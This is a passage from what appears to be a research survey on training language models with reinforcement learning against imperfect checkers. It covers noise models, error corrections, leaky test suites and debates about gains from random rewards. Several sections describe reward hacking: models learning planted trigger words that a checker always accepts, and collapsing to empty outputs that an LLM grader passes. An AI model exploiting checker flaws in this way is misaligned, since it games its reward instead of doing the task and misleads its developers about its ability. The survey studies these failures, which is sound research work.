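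In a model with one logit for correct outputs and one for wrong outputs, the noise still means that a gradient estimate needs about 1.8 times as many samples at the start of training to reach the same relative error. The noise also makes a KL penalty relatively stronger, because it shrinks the reward gap between correct and wrong outputs from 1 to 0.7. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy is correct 65% of the time under true verdicts and 50% under noisy ones.

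Selection could exceed its ceiling by scoring each output several times, but only if the errors are independent between scorings. If they are, and the program keeps only outputs that pass three scorings, 99.2% of the outputs it keeps are correct.

### Rate and fate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how accuracy changes over a whole GRPO run with fresh errors. In their simplest model an output is either correct or wrong, and accuracy a follows

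da/dt = η · (J/σ) · a² · (1 − a)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts, which is √(q(1 − q)) for a pass rate of q = f + J · a. One factor of a(1 − a) comes from the gradient, and the other comes from converting a change in logits into a change in probabilities. Everything except J is positive, so accuracy climbs to 1 if J is positive, stays where it is on average if J is zero, and falls to 0 if J is negative. Noise that leaves J positive changes only how fast accuracy climbs.

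In the worked case, J/σ is 1.64 at the start, compared with 2.5 for true verdicts, so learning begins about two thirds as fast. Any false negatives also slow the last stage, where the share of wrong outputs eventually shrinks like 1/t rather than 1/t², the rate with a perfect checker. This happens because the verdicts keep varying even when nearly every output is correct.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen-2.5-3B for two epochs on Python problems, with artificial errors in the reward. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, but the final scores depended on the noise. For J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a clean reward. Two epochs are too few for the noisy runs to catch up.

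The formula also accounts for the difference between the two noisy runs. At an accuracy of 20% and J = 0.3, σ is 0.24 if all errors are false negatives and 0.43 if all are false positives, so accuracy rises 1.8 times as fast with false negatives as with false positives. Above 50% accuracy, it rises faster with false positives, so which error is more harmful depends on the model's current accuracy.

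In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with no rewards reversed. The gradient points the wrong way on the reversed questions, but the model uses the same parameters for all questions, so the gradient from the other 60% can outweigh it. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the theory does not predict.

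Plesner and colleagues found that flipping all verdicts in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. Group normalisation probably contributes to this difference. If all eight outputs in a group are correct, flipping every verdict leaves them tied, so the group causes no update. Flipping only one verdict gives that correct output an advantage of −2.65.

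### When the checker repeats its errors

The derivation fails if the same wrong outputs pass every time, as they do with a fixed set of unit tests.

Suppose a model can write the correct answer in 20 ways, each with probability 1%. It also gives one wrong answer that the checker always accepts, with probability 8%, and another that the checker always rejects, with probability 72%. The false-positive rate is again 0.1, and there are no false negatives. Best-of-n with a large n returns a correct answer 71% of the time, the same as with fresh errors at this rate.

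Suppose small exact gradient steps train the model, and each output has its own logit. The accepted wrong answer gets eight times the push of any single correct phrasing, because the model produces it eight times as often. Accuracy first rises from 20% to about 46%, since training suppresses the rejected answer. It then falls towards zero, and is about 26% when 99% of outputs pass. Training ends above the ceiling of selection when errors are fresh, but can end far below it when they repeat.

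The outcome depends on how the outputs are distributed. If the model wrote the correct answer in only one way, with probability 20%, that answer would get the largest push and training would converge on it. In a real language model the 20 phrasings also share parameters, so a step that favours one usually helps the others. Wrong outputs are dangerous when they share a feature that is easy to reproduce, such as an opening phrase.

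Egashira and colleagues tested this on arithmetic tasks with a rule-based checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, Egashira's team made the checker accept any answer that contained a trigger. With "python" as the trigger, the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a clean checker. With the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause similar damage, because it raised the expected reward too little. The loss of accuracy tracked the product of the advantage that the trigger gave and how often the model used it before training.

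Models also find triggers that nobody planted. In another experiment in the same survey, a language model graded answers to mathematics problems as pass or fail, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed. Most of the collapsed runs settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps. An empty output is an extreme case of the accepted wrong answer above, since there is only one way to write it.

### False positives in an ordinary test suite

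Planted triggers and gullible judges may be unusually easy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examines errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of programming tasks. The study's main comparison and criteria were fixed in advance. Two groups of runs, with five seeds per group, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 400 steps on the same 250 tasks. One group's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from an extended suite, MBPP+, with about 105 per task.

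The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more training reward than the extended tests. On 292 new tasks, however, the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained on the extended tests. The upper limit on the gap was 0.75 points, half the margin set for the study. The new tasks also used extended tests, which if anything favours the models trained on such tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests stayed near 15% throughout training.

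Inspection of all 2,821 such programs showed that only about 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extended tests or their inputs. Still, in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage in the group went to programs that failed the extended tests.

Training did not concentrate on the wrong programs that the tests accepted, probably because they had too little in common. In the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs that were actually wrong differed from one another. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, so the tests failed to correct them but did not introduce them. Of the 11 persistent errors, 9 were at least as common among the untrained models' accepted wrong programs as they were after training.

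False positives also did not grow in further runs of 800 steps with two other models, of 1.3 billion and 1 billion parameters. The evidence for the smaller model is weak, because a four-point rise would have had about a 63% chance of going unnoticed. Larger models might also find patterns that these models could not.

The study's most useful result for developers is a check that takes little compute and helps identify, before training, the tasks likely to produce the most false positives. The check sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Ranking tasks by this count correlated at 0.80 with ranking them by false positives during training. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of these false positives.

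Gupta and Joshi reconcile such results by asking whether the model can learn to trigger an error. Errors it can trigger lead to stagnation or collapse, random errors mostly slow learning, and systematic errors it cannot trigger stay bounded or reduce accuracy gradually. This distinction fits the derivation above, but of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so other model families may behave differently.

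### Correcting for known error rates

If f and m are known, a program can reverse the shift and the rescaling. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this the backward correction:

corrected reward = (r − f) / (1 − f − m)

For f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a failure. A correct output then receives 1 on average and a wrong one 0. When f + m is close to 1, the small denominator makes the corrected rewards very noisy.

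Their forward correction needs only m. It gives ∇ ln π a weight of m for a passing output and m − 1 for a failing one, here 0.2 and −0.8. The weight averages zero for correct outputs and −J for wrong ones, so training improves the model only by making wrong outputs less likely.

Both corrections only shift and rescale a two-valued reward. For example, the forward weights equal r − (1 − m), which is the uncorrected reward minus a baseline of 1 − m. So neither correction changes the direction of the expected update in plain policy gradient, and GRPO's normalisation would cancel both. Cai and colleagues avoid this cancellation by putting the corrected weights directly into the update.

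Their experiments with real checkers used the forward correction. A rule-based checker gave the reward, and a small language model re-examined a random sample of the outputs it had rejected to keep a running estimate of m. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 25.2% to 41.1% with the rule-based reward alone and to 43.1% with the correction. Across four models, the correction added between 1.4 and 2.4 points. Replacing the rules with a language model as the judge gave only 29.6%.

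A test with artificial errors produced a much larger difference. The false-positive rate was 0.2, and the false-negative rate was 0.05 or 0.45 depending on the format of the answer. Uncorrected training lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. A hash of the answer's text determined whether the verdict was wrong, so identical texts always received the same verdict. But a model rarely writes the same long solution twice, so apart from their dependence on format, these errors behave almost as if they were drawn at random for each answer.

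This gain is hard to attribute to correcting error rates alone. Correct answers passed at least 55% of the time in either format and wrong ones 20% of the time, so the uncorrected reward still favoured correct answers. Such noise should slow learning but not push the model below its starting point. The corrected runs also skip the normalisation step, which would cancel the correction, so they scale advantages differently from the uncorrected run. An uncorrected run with a plain baseline in place of normalisation would show how much of the gain comes from this difference.

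Knowing the error rates does not help when the errors follow the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given. The forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

### Gains from random rewards

When f + m = 1, the verdict is random and the expected policy gradient is zero. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct verdicts.

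Other poor rewards also produced gains. In the first version of the paper, Shao and colleagues report a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers and 13.8 points from rewarding only the format. These results suggest that the starting model matters more than the reward, at least for this model and test. The same rewards often failed to improve Llama3 and OLMo2 models.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how much training on one batch can raise the probability of each token in an output. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts at probability 0.01 stops contributing to the update once it reaches 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 can't become 20% more likely, so the upper limit doesn't affect it. Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes code as part of its reasoning without running it, and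 the share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training with random rewards. If this explanation is right, the gains should disappear when training takes only one step per batch, because clipping then has no effect. The gains should also occur only in models whose existing habits lead to better answers.

A second explanation is that the model saw the test questions in pretraining and training brings out remembered answers. If so, wrong or random rewards should produce no gain on new questions. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. On a test whose questions were not in the pretraining data, Wu and colleagues found stable gains only from correct rewards. The gains that Shao and colleagues reported also largely vanished on AIME 2025.

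Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. They prove a bound on the bias from clipping and conclude that the bias is too small to act as a learning signal. They also report gains for Llama and QwQ models, which Qwen2.5-Math's memorisation cannot explain. In their analysis, clipping lowers entropy, making the model's outputs more predictable. They find that lower entropy alone does not guarantee a gain, although other researchers had improved models by minimising it directly. They point instead to the strength of the starting model. Random rewards do less damage to an accurate model because it produces few wrong outputs that a coin toss could reward.

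The gains may also be smaller than they look. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the scores reported in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', with official or standardised evaluations of the same models. They argue that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training. If the starting model loses points by presenting its answers badly, any training that fixes the presentation will appear to improve its reasoning. The 13.8-point gain from a format reward fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues report that Oertell and colleagues also attribute such gains to evaluation artefacts, and found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning.

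### Identical samples, different models

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separate some of these explanations by training different checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated school arithmetic problems. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining. The other came shortly afterwards, early in mid-training, a stage that uses more carefully chosen and task-focused text. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers, and both then trained on each set with the same random rewards, in 16 runs per combination:

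| Answers from | Checkpoint in training | Accuracy before | Mean gain, points | Best run's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the number of wrong answers that happened to be rewarded cannot be the whole explanation. Better answers also helped both checkpoints, which fits Chen and colleagues' account. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised their solutions, but mid-training may have included the same type of problem.

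In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens, so there was nothing to solve. A mid-training checkpoint scored 20.5% on real test problems before this training. The best of 32 runs reached 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and give the final answer in a set form. Without that instruction, no measurement exceeded 23%. The model had apparently learned to apply skills it already had, or to present its answers properly. Mao and colleagues concede that it may just have found a more reliable way of generating answers.

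Judging random rewards by their best runs makes them look more effective than they are, because choosing the best run by its test score uses the correct answers, which the rewards did not contain. Average gains are a fairer measure, and across twelve mid-training checkpoints they ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, with only three above 10. At the checkpoint with the highest average gain, four of eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

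The reward matters far more for other models than the claim about Qwen suggests. Rewarding OLMo-2 with correct verdicts at the end of pretraining raised its accuracy by 79.5 points on average, while random verdicts raised it by 4.3.

| Explanation | Prediction for random rewards | Evidence on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions seen in pretraining | No gain on new questions | Little gain for Qwen on newer tests, but some OLMo-2 checkpoints gain on new problems |
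| Clipping | No gain with one step per batch | Chen and colleagues calculate that the bias is too small |
| Lower entropy | Any method that makes outputs more predictable helps | Chen and colleagues find it insufficient |
| Accuracy of the starting model's answers | Equal gains from equal answers and rewards | Mao and colleagues find unequal gains |
| Weak measurement of the starting model | Gains shrink with a better prompt | A reward for format alone gives Qwen 13.8 points |

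Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute open because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models. Several explanations could be true at once. Memory could account for much of the gain on MATH-500, and presentation for much of the gain on new arithmetic. Testing the explanations together would require runs with and without clipping on several model families, averaged over many seeds. The runs would need problems written after the models' training and a well-chosen prompt for the starting model. Until then, they recommend that anyone who reports a gain from a new reward also train the same model with random rewards and with a reward for format alone.
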